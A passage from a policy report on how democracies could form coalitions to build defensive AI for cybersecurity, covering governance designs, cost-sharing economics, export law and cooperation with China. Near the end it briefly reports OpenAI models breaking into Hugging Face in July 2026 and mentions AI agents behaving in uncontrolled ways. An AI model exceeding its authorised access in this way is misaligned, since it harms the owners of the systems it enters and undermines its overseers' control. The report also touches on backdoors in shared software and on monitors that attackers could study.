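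Even core members may not get access to every model they need, because companies own the models. Britain's institute, for example, reportedly did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A core built on agreements between governments would also need contracts with the companies that guarantee its members access.

### One joint laboratory

Another way to avoid depending on foreign companies is to build a shared laboratory, which supporters often call a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 because none could easily afford the equipment alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible AI version, which would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with cybersecurity as one of several applications.

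The first members would be EU countries, close neighbours such as Norway, and a few trusted partners including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and see the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less but see only the less sensitive projects. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on secret technology.

Universities and companies across Europe would carry out most of the laboratory's less sensitive projects, under programme directors with wide freedom to choose partners. The laboratory's own staff would do the dangerous work in secure buildings. Petropoulos and colleagues give AI for cybersecurity as an example of such dual-use work, so most defensive AI that finds software flaws would stay inside the laboratory.

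A board with one political representative per member country would make the main decisions. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. An executive director would manage daily work without political interference. Companies could advise, supply equipment, fund projects and license the results, but would have no vote on the board.

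Petropoulos and colleagues suggest three levels of release for models:

1. The laboratory would publish models that were safe enough to release openly.
2. It would license the weights of riskier models to approved companies.
3. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them from there.

The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. This estimate comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations. The upper figure is roughly €12 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the laboratory's annual budget would be around 2% of theirs.

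The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the companies' equipment serves customers. Abecassis and colleagues roughly project that a leading computing cluster in 2028 will cost about $21 billion. The laboratory could probably afford one, but AI chips last only about four years, and a single cluster would not keep the laboratory at the frontier for long.

To save time, Petropoulos and colleagues would set the laboratory up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. The EU's supercomputing body is a Joint Undertaking and was operating 10 months after it was proposed. But it has struggled to hire specialists, and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. A joint laboratory would need much more freedom over pay and recruitment.

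The EU has so far planned something smaller. The think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, said that RAISE, a planned EU body for AI in science, could become the research part of such a laboratory if the EU designed it well. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the joint research centre Europe needs.

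#### Concentration of power

A joint laboratory would put researchers, computers and secrets under one management. If the wrong people gained control of it, members would have no other laboratory to turn to. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an extreme version in which one international institution would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. The paper left open whether banning all others was politically possible.

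The European proposal is far less extreme because companies and other countries could continue their own research. The laboratory would be an additional developer in a field where the United States and China already have most of the computing power. Although it would concentrate power within Europe, it would spread power more evenly across the world.

The laboratory's voting rules would stop any one government from giving orders alone, although countries that paid more would have more influence. The two expert boards in the European plan could only advise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a project run by the American government have a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of a new model. A European laboratory could have a board with the same power.

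These rules do not prevent disputes between members. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Aventine that he could not imagine countries contributing large sums without fighting over who controlled the technology. Fixed voting rules could limit such disputes, but members would first have to agree on how many votes each would get for its contribution.

### A partnership led by the United States

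One way to limit disputes over control is to let one country decide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) examines a partnership of the American government, its democratic allies and leading AI companies. The allies might include Britain, EU countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The partners would jointly pay for very large computing clusters and train the most advanced models.

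Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and get different levels of access and technology depending on their contributions. In the AI partnership, the clusters would be on American soil and American security agencies would protect them. Companies would help build the systems and make a profit. The project would begin with one cluster and one model, and grow only if that trial succeeded.

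The United States would probably inform or consult its partners and then make decisions itself. Belfield expects it to reject any system in which it could be outvoted or a single member could block a decision. Members could use a finished model through an online service, or an approved organisation in each country could run its own copy under supervision.

Allies have much to offer in return. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to make advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and Canada has cheap energy. Belfield also thinks working with allies would make the project safer, since a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments and companies had to know about it.

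Belfield ranked this partnership against a purely private project and a purely American government project on seven qualities. The partnership came first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It came second on security, because more countries would have access, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements.

The main objection is that every ally would depend on decisions made in Washington. Belfield replies that allies could negotiate terms before joining, object to later decisions and leave. They could also threaten to use their chips, energy and talent in their own project. Belfield acknowledges that this threat is limited, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. Leaving would also become harder once an ally had spent money on data centres in another country.

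Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but the United States shut them out of decisions and refused to share the bomb with them after the war. Allies in a similar AI partnership would be safer if each already held a working copy of the defences it needed.

### Comparing the designs

| | Network | Circles | Joint laboratory | US-led partnership |
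|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Several democracies | United States and Britain first; more countries in the outer circles | EU countries and trusted partners | United States and democratic allies |
| Who employs the researchers | Independent non-profit laboratories | Mostly private companies | The laboratory for sensitive work; partner institutions for much of the rest | Probably the participating companies |
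| Who holds the secrets | All the laboratories | Core governments and their contractors | In-house teams, with access for full members | American-run sites; approved organisations abroad may hold models |
| Role of companies | Develop safe by-products | Do most of the work | Advise, supply, fund and license | Invest, build and profit |
| Who decides | Umbrella body sets the rules; voting system unspecified | Core governments; voting system unspecified | Board with weighted votes; director handles daily work | United States, after consulting the others |

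A coalition could also combine these designs. The plan from Abecassis and colleagues has several sites under a common leadership, which places it between the network and the joint laboratory. The core governments in the Hoover design could hire a non-profit laboratory for work that companies found unprofitable.

### How each design would handle a new attack

Suppose Britain, which could belong to all four coalitions, discovers an AI program spreading between hospitals. The program enters through a flaw in common appointment software and rewrites itself each time it spreads, so existing detectors miss it. Hospitals need a fix for the flaw and a new detector. None of the proposals includes an example like this, so some of the steps below are inferences from their rules.

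Under any of the designs, Britain could release the repair through coordinated disclosure, so hospitals in non-member countries would get it at the same time as everyone else. The detector is harder to share, because publishing it would help attackers evade it.

In a network of national laboratories, British officials would report a malicious program spreading through hospitals to their country's laboratory, which would alert the others. Several laboratories could build detectors in parallel, so a mistake in one would matter less. Each member government would then install a detector in its own hospitals. Under Bengio's confidentiality rule, non-members might never receive a copy, yet their infected hospitals could keep spreading the program to members. To address this, the laboratories could run the detector themselves and let hospitals in non-member countries send them suspicious files.

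In the Hoover design, the British institute would tell the American one about the attack, and together they would hire a company to build the detector, perhaps using classified intelligence. The company could add the detector to security products that hospitals already use. A French hospital with one of these products might be safe within days, even if the French government knew little about the attack. Hospitals without one would have to wait for public guidance, and an American export ban could stop foreign customers from getting the detector at all.

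A joint laboratory's own staff would do the job in a secure building. But Petropoulos and colleagues want new research programmes to start with three months of preparation, which is too slow for a spreading attack. The laboratory would need a permanent emergency team, which their plan does not include. Member governments and licensed companies would install the detector. The board might have to vote before non-members could receive it, unless the board had already delegated that decision.

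In the American-led partnership, Britain would tell the US government, which would decide how widely to share the news. Companies would build the detector on the American clusters, and approved organisations would run it in each member country. The United States would probably get the detector first. Belfield leaves open how countries outside the partnership should benefit, so their access would depend on American policy.

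The Hoover design would probably protect the most hospitals in the first week, because the companies already have customers and ways to update their products. If the first detector failed, the network would cope best. A coalition of any design could avoid much of the delay by agreeing beforehand who may offer a detector to non-members in an emergency, and by keeping a hosted version ready for those non-members.

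## How could members divide the work and the cost?

Once members have agreed on who decides, they still have to agree on who pays, and each has a reason to let the others do it. Economists call this free riding, and it is a risk whenever people can benefit from something without helping to pay for it.

Suppose a coalition has five equal members, and each euro a member spends on defence is worth 0.30 euros to every member, including the one that spends it. A member that spends a euro alone loses 0.70 euros, so none would do it, even though that euro is worth 1.50 euros to the five together. The table shows what happens if some members each spend one euro and the rest spend nothing.

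| Members that pay | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | None left |

All five members are better off if everyone pays than if nobody does, but any one of them could get 1.20 instead of 0.50 by dropping out while the others kept paying. The other four could hardly threaten to stop in response, since they would still gain 0.20 each by carrying on. If a second member left, the remaining three would lose money. A treaty that takes effect only when all five have signed would help at the start, because each country would then be choosing between 0.50 and nothing.

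A coalition that keeps its work secret can press members to keep paying, because it can cut off those that stop. Publishing the work removes this sanction and also weakens the motive to join. If the coalition publishes, a sixth country gets the same 0.30 from each of the five euros, or 1.50 in all, without paying. If it joined and spent a euro of its own, its net gain would fall to 0.80. If the work were secret, it would gain 0.80 by joining and nothing by staying out.

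Members may also gain when outsiders can defend themselves, for instance because fewer viruses reach them. If this raised each member's return from 0.30 to 0.40 per euro spent, the five members would together get 2.00 from every euro, and publishing would be worth more to them than secrecy. Members would still have a reason to free ride, because each would get back less than it spent. The coalition would need some other way to make them pay, such as a binding budget.

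### Three kinds of shared good

The example assumes that protection depends on total spending. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many shared goods work differently. Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using city walls as an illustration. Protection depends on total effort if a wall's strength comes from the combined work of its builders. It depends on the weakest link if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and on the best effort if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

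Defensive AI involves all three kinds of task. Producing test data depends mostly on total effort, because each member's examples add to the collection. Building the strongest flaw-finding model depends on the best single effort, because ten mediocre models are no substitute for a good one. Repairing software everywhere is a weakest-link task if an attacker who gets into one badly maintained hospital can reach the rest from there.

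#### Total effort: test data

In Varian's model, a member gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort. It keeps adding effort until the value of a slightly better chance of success no longer covers the cost. With two members, this happens when

**vP′(x₁ + x₂) = c**

where P′ is the increase in the chance of success from one more unit of effort. The member with the highest ratio of v to c wants the most effort. Once it has done that much, the other has no reason to add anything, so one member does all the work and the other rides free.

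The member that does the work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. Suppose that country A values success at 40 and pays 2 per unit of effort, while country B values it at 10 and pays only 1. Let the chance of success be 1 − e^(−x), where x is total effort. If each country decides alone, A does all the work, spending 6.0 for a 95% chance of success. If they planned together, B would do the work for 3.9, and the chance would be 98%. But B would not do that much unless A paid for most of it. A coalition should therefore give the work to members that can do it cheaply and well, and charge those with the most to lose.

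Members should also announce their contributions at the same time. Varian shows that a country that commits first can sometimes choose to do nothing, knowing that the others will do the work. The system is then no more reliable than if everyone had chosen at once, and often less.

#### Best effort: the strongest model

In Varian's model, the incentives for best effort are the same as for total effort, and one member again does everything. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be worst for best-effort goods and mildest for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly supported both predictions. They also noted that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, though governments, which have budgets to defend, may behave differently from players in an experiment.

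To build the strongest model, the members would do best to fund the most capable team, wherever it is. Each member also has more reason to wait for others to pay for this task than for any other, so it needs the firmest financial commitments.

#### Weakest link: repairs

No member gains from repairing its software more carefully than the least careful member does, so reliability depends on the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If all members are alike, none has a reason to free ride, because doing less would lower its own protection too. They can still get stuck doing little repair work if each expects the others to neglect it.

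Members of a real coalition would have very different costs for the same work. Varian shows that adding members with differing costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer may be able to do the work more cheaply, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may find the work very expensive. An expanding coalition could therefore collect better test data but find it harder to keep everyone's software repaired.

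The legal remedy in Varian's paper is a standard of care, under which anyone who falls below it pays for the damage. A coalition could similarly set a deadline for installing critical repairs and fine members that miss it. However, fining a health ministry that cannot afford technicians would not get the repairs installed. Richer members would protect themselves better by paying for the technicians.

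#### Why pooling can deter attackers

Varian also considers an attacker who spends money to make the system fail. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to potential loss is lower than the attacker's ratio of cost to potential gain. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps going. Suppose a unit of defence costs 1 and a failure would cost each of five members 2. The defender's ratio is 0.5 for one member alone but 0.1 for all five together, so an attacker with a ratio of 0.3 would persist against a single member and give up against the coalition. The model is very simple, but it shows how members can jointly pay for a defence that none of them could justify alone.

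### Paying in cash or in kind

CERN's members pay in cash, broadly in line with their national incomes. According to CERN, its 25 member states owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2 million francs. Associate members add 43 million, including 19 million from India.

The joint European AI laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would cost up to about €12 billion a year, roughly ten times as much. If members paid the same percentages as they do at CERN, Germany would pay about €2.5 billion of that and Estonia €20 million. Cash contributions suit model development because they let a director hire the best team and change plans quickly.

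Governments that pay in cash still want work for their own companies. In CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses*, a country's return on supply contracts is its share of those contracts divided by its share of the budget. A country that pays 5% of the budget and wins 4% of the contracts has a return of 0.80, and CERN classes any member below 1.00 as "poorly balanced".

The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, make 90% of their contributions in kind, as components, systems and buildings. ITER's *Manufacturing* puts Europe's share at about 45.5%, with 9.1% each for China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. To keep the shares fair when market prices change, ITER values every component in a special ITER currency. This arrangement gives each member's industry experience in making fusion equipment, and all members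 receive all the scientific results and intellectual property.

#### What ITER's delays can teach

Dividing the manufacturing among members made ITER very complicated. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, describes how six members produced superconducting cable and sent it to magnet makers on three continents. Producing the cable and magnets took about 17 years. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. NucNet (2022) reported that on some sections, the edges to be welded together were outside the permitted dimensions. Some cooling pipes had also cracked.

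In July 2024 ITER postponed its main fusion experiments from 2035 to 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, faulty components, overly optimistic planning and a pause demanded by the French nuclear regulator. All these problems could also have occurred in a project with one manufacturer.

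Some of ITER's trouble seems to come from how the work was divided. Michel Claessens, an ITER fellow, told The Economist that every country had insisted on making critical components, which led to a poor allocation of the work (Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* summarises the article). Monocle reports that the paperwork for shipping parts to and from Russia under EU sanctions caused long delays. Payment in kind also makes the total cost hard to determine. Physics World reports that Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, declined to give reporters a figure in 2024 because of the complexity of the funding.

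ITER has done better since it reorganised. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine reactor modules almost half a year ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to Channel 24's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. Having two manufacturers for the vessel also helped, because South Korea made four sections instead of the two it had agreed to, and the European team drew on the Korean manufacturers' experience.

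A coalition writing software could fix mismatched parts much more easily than ITER could. Engineers can test two programs together every day, while ITER had to rebuild the edges of steel sections that weigh hundreds of tonnes. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that separately built systems can be hard to combine, but engineers adapted parts of the winning system within days. ITER is a closer parallel for data centres. Delays would also harm a defensive coalition more than they harmed ITER, because the coalition's head start over attackers may last only about half a year.

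A mix of cash and in-kind contributions would probably work best. Members could pay for the central engineering team and contribute what only they can supply, such as records of local attacks, reviewers who speak the language, or cheap electricity. They would still have to agree on what these contributions are worth, which is harder for attack records than for equipment such as magnets.

### Which work should members duplicate?

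A backup is useful only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the original. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. If half of each detector's misses came from a shared weakness, about 5% would. Backups can also make people careless. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that assigning more people to the same job can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others to do it.

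**Model development.** Leading models are very expensive to develop, and most of the money would be wasted if five countries each built the same one. A second team is worth paying for if it uses different data and methods and answers to a different government. If each team had an independent 5% chance of failing in a year, adding a second would cut the chance of total failure from 5% to 0.25%. A third would cost as much as the second but remove much less risk.

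**Computing power.** Splitting a training cluster among five countries to satisfy them all would be wasteful, because the chips exchange data constantly during training. Running a finished detector takes far less equipment, so a small second site in another country could keep it working if a power cut, an attack or a government order shut down the first.

**Threat information.** It is useful for two countries to report the same attack, since the second report helps to confirm the first and shows that the attack is spreading. But one shared database in a common format, with one or two backup copies, would be enough. More copies would add to the risk of a leak.

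Members can share most of their tests, so a Korean test, for example, only has to be written once. But if every laboratory tunes its detector to the same tests, all the detectors may miss the same attacks. A separate team should therefore keep a second set of tests that no developer has seen.

One good repair to a program serves all its users, so usually only one team needs to write it. Critical flaws are an exception, because AI-written repairs are sometimes wrong and choosing among several reduces the errors. Each organisation still needs staff or a supplier to install the repair, because nobody can install it for everyone.

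Members could write one training course for users and translate it. The teaching has to happen locally, in the language and on the equipment that people use at work. A hospital should train at least two people so that one is available when the other is away.

### How export law affects shared work

Members also need legal permission to share some kinds of work. American law matters most, because American companies make many of the leading models and the chips that run them. The Export Administration Regulations let the US Commerce Department require a licence before someone sends certain technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States.

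US export regulations largely exempt published work. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once the public can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Posting them on a public website is enough. The exceptions are some encryption software and computer files for making guns.

The exemption begins before publication, so authors may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) also exempts the results of fundamental research that people intend to publish, but not controlled software supplied for the research. A laboratory could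 therefore write an open paper with a foreign university without a licence, but need one to give the university a controlled model for the experiments.

Work that a coalition shares only among its members does not count as published. It does not always need an export licence, but the US government can suddenly require one, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally unusual. It required a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that using software remotely was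 not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

If the department can do this, vetted access is legally fragile even when no weights leave the country. The order shut out ENISA, while early testers such as Cisco and Dragos kept a preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). When selected American organisations got access back two weeks later, the department's exemption also covered their foreign employees. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that, to get the order lifted entirely, Anthropic agreed to coordinate its release procedures with the government and report malicious activity to it.

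US export rules for model weights have also favoured openness. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted open ones (Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The government decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the export category for weights (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The removal makes closed weights somewhat easier to share with allies, though the Commerce Department could still restrict a particular model by letter.

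The November rule makes it harder to share computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, it newly requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for American-owned users. Singapore belongs to the international network of AI institutes, so a coalition that wanted a data centre there might need a licence for the chips. The rule also restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations.

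American export rules exempt technology that is available to the public, so they favour publication over selective sharing. This is a good reason to publish guidance, methods and tools that a coalition already considers safe to release, since foreign partners can then use them without waiting for a licence. But the exemption applies regardless of how much a technology would help attackers, so it does little to justify publishing the weights of a misuse detector. For work that has to stay closed, members should negotiate a licence or exemption covering each named institute before they start, and place working copies of essential defences in more than one country while they still have permission.

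## What could be shared with rival states?

A coalition may want to share some of its work with states it does not trust, because a malicious program that spreads unchecked through Chinese hospitals can also reach European ones. Rivals have cooperated on such problems before. The United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, and their researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But a joint project could give a rival something to use against the coalition later, and the likelihood of that depends on what the two sides work on.

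### How cooperation can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety. One is that the work makes AI more capable everywhere. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models safer but also improved their performance. A state that wanted to keep such gains to itself would lose by sharing the research.

The work may also help the rival in particular, which worries the leading country most. Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, is an example of both effects. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI research around the world. Foreign ventures like it also significantly boosted China's technology industry.

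Joint work can also expose secrets. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI could do to a power grid need to know the grid's weak points, and a rival in the project would learn them too. Finally, a partner could use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

Publishing a finished tool avoids some of these problems. A rival can study the code but can't access the coalition's computers or tamper with the work. For some defences, publication may therefore be safer than joint development, even though it gives the tool to everyone.

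### Four areas of research

The table condenses how Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Small if both sides check only agreed facts | Possible through inspections or chip designs | A backdoor could hide cheating |
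| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct access, but states may push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since many tools have several uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or backdoors |
| Evaluation | Mostly indirect | Significant for some testing techniques | High for tests of hacking or weapons skills | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

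Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its equipment, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It can reveal less than an open-ended investigation. For example, an inspector can ask whether a model was trained on a particular dataset and get only a yes or no, without learning what other data the company used. The Open Skies Treaty limited disclosure in a similar way by letting members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

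Some secrets could still leak, since inspectors in a data centre might see how its owner protects it. A country that helped write the checking software could also hide a flaw that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it. Neither side would trust a checking tool that only the other could examine, which is one of the better arguments for openness in a coalition's work.

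Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know. Countries have long agreed on cryptographic standards while keeping their own implementations secure. The main danger is political, because a government may promote a standard that favours its own companies.

Sharing computing infrastructure is riskier than sharing testing software, because a cluster intended for safety research could also train a harmful model. The international network of AI institutes has already used testing software from Britain and Singapore in a joint exercise.

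Sharing evaluation methods can be risky because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A rival that learned a better way to test hacking ability might also learn how to make its own model better at hacking. Sharing tests for false or biased answers carries much less of this risk.

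Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. However, they did not compare the benefits, and a protocol may look safe partly because it achieves little. They also did not assess defensive AI separately, but they think rivals could jointly evaluate systems that monitor AI without the risks of evaluating the models themselves. Bengio, a co-author, had warned in 2023 that attackers would study published defences. The same worry applies here, because a report on which attacks a monitor misses would help anyone planning one.

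### Two nuclear precedents

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if a rogue officer on either side could not start a war. The early locks were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

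Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whose study of these transfers Bucknall and colleagues cite, stresses that this simplicity mattered. Engineers can pass on the idea of a simple lock in a conversation or a short document. Designers built later locks more deeply into the weapon, so a useful explanation might reveal how the weapon worked. Complex devices also require practical know-how, which people usually learn by working together. Rival governments rarely allow that unless their scientists already trust one another.

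Defensive AI tools also differ in how much sharing them would reveal. A written procedure for testing whether a model deceives its operators is like an early lock, because another country can use it without seeing anyone else's model. A monitor that reads the internal activity of a company's best model is more like a later lock, because explaining it fully could reveal a good deal about the model.

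RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the locks. Contact between experts can make cooperation possible later, but helping China make its AI safer could also advance its AI capabilities. The commentary therefore treats risk-management protocols and incident reporting as safer subjects than technical work.

Such contacts take years to build and can outlast official ones. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that American and Chinese scientists began to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that work on nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon followed. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement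 on the subject, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

The other precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A 1974 treaty had limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from far away. Scientists from both countries tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for verification.

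The experiment is a good model for AI in that the two sides tested the measuring tools together without sharing weapons. But an underground explosion is hard to hide, and the treaty limited only one quantity. A training run, by contrast, can look much like other work in a data centre, and the United States and China have not agreed on a limit that anyone could check.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this access could leak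 sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They accept both because they believe that racing to build superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even an advanced AI project run by the American government alone should develop ways to verify future agreements and work with other countries on verification standards. A coalition could start this research before it had a treaty to verify.

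### What researchers from both sides propose

In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. Contributors to the resulting document, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, came from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It recommends that competitors cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", where they lose little by sharing. These include some verification methods, risk-management standards, risk evaluations and thresholds for unacceptable risk. It also calls for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and common filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data.

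The contributors compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. They argue that an accident anywhere could make people everywhere reluctant to use AI. That argument is convincing for accidents but weaker for defences against attack. No aircraft maker wants its competitor's planes to crash, whereas a government that spies on its rivals benefits when they leave software flaws unrepaired.

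The Consensus is more willing than Bucknall and colleagues to include evaluations. It discusses a secure test environment that could reduce the risk of exposure, because the evaluator would not see the model's weights and the developer would not see the exact tests. Researchers know such arrangements are possible, but engineers still have to make them practical. The two documents agree on verification and standards, but Bengio, Bucknall and Sören Mindermann contributed to both, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

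A group at Chinese institutions wrote the World Internet Conference's November 2026 review of AI governance, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The review describes "coordinated governance" as cooperation on evaluation, verification, incident response and capacity building, with a clear division of responsibilities. Countries would share evidence about risks, records of who was accountable and the information needed to respond.

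The review proposes five kinds of joint action:

1. Make safety evaluations comparable and open to review.
2. Check whether developers keep their safety commitments.
3. Report incidents and respond to them together.
4. Coordinate the governance of AI agents and open models.
5. Give more countries usable testing tools, methods and case studies.

This list overlaps heavily with the Singapore proposals, which suggests that Chinese and Western researchers could agree on an agenda. The list does not commit Beijing to anything, since the review says it represents no country's position. It also leaves out military AI, where distrust is greatest.

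### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on the September results. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. They also agreed to create a communication channel for incidents.

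China confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the fact sheet does not specify who will run it, how it will work or which incidents it covers, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out. The best clue to which incidents it might cover comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who before the summit mentioned AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

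The November agreement is much less certain. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and did not want AI to carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, however, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording does not mention military decisions.

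| Meeting | What the governments published | What an American official said |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The talks covered uncontrolled agents and attacks by non-state groups |
| Shenzhen, November | Xinhua: Xi called for joint work on security risks and for human control of AI | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions |

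TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major military action, and whether a person who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is really involved. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

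Neither 2026 meeting committed the countries to share any defensive technology. Trump told reporters that America was at least a year ahead and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." The estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones suggest a smaller lead, around half a year, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. But those estimates compare only released models, and either country may have better unreleased ones.

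An incident channel could still be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which did not at first know who was responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. Washington could have used a channel to explain what had happened, though Beijing might not have believed it.

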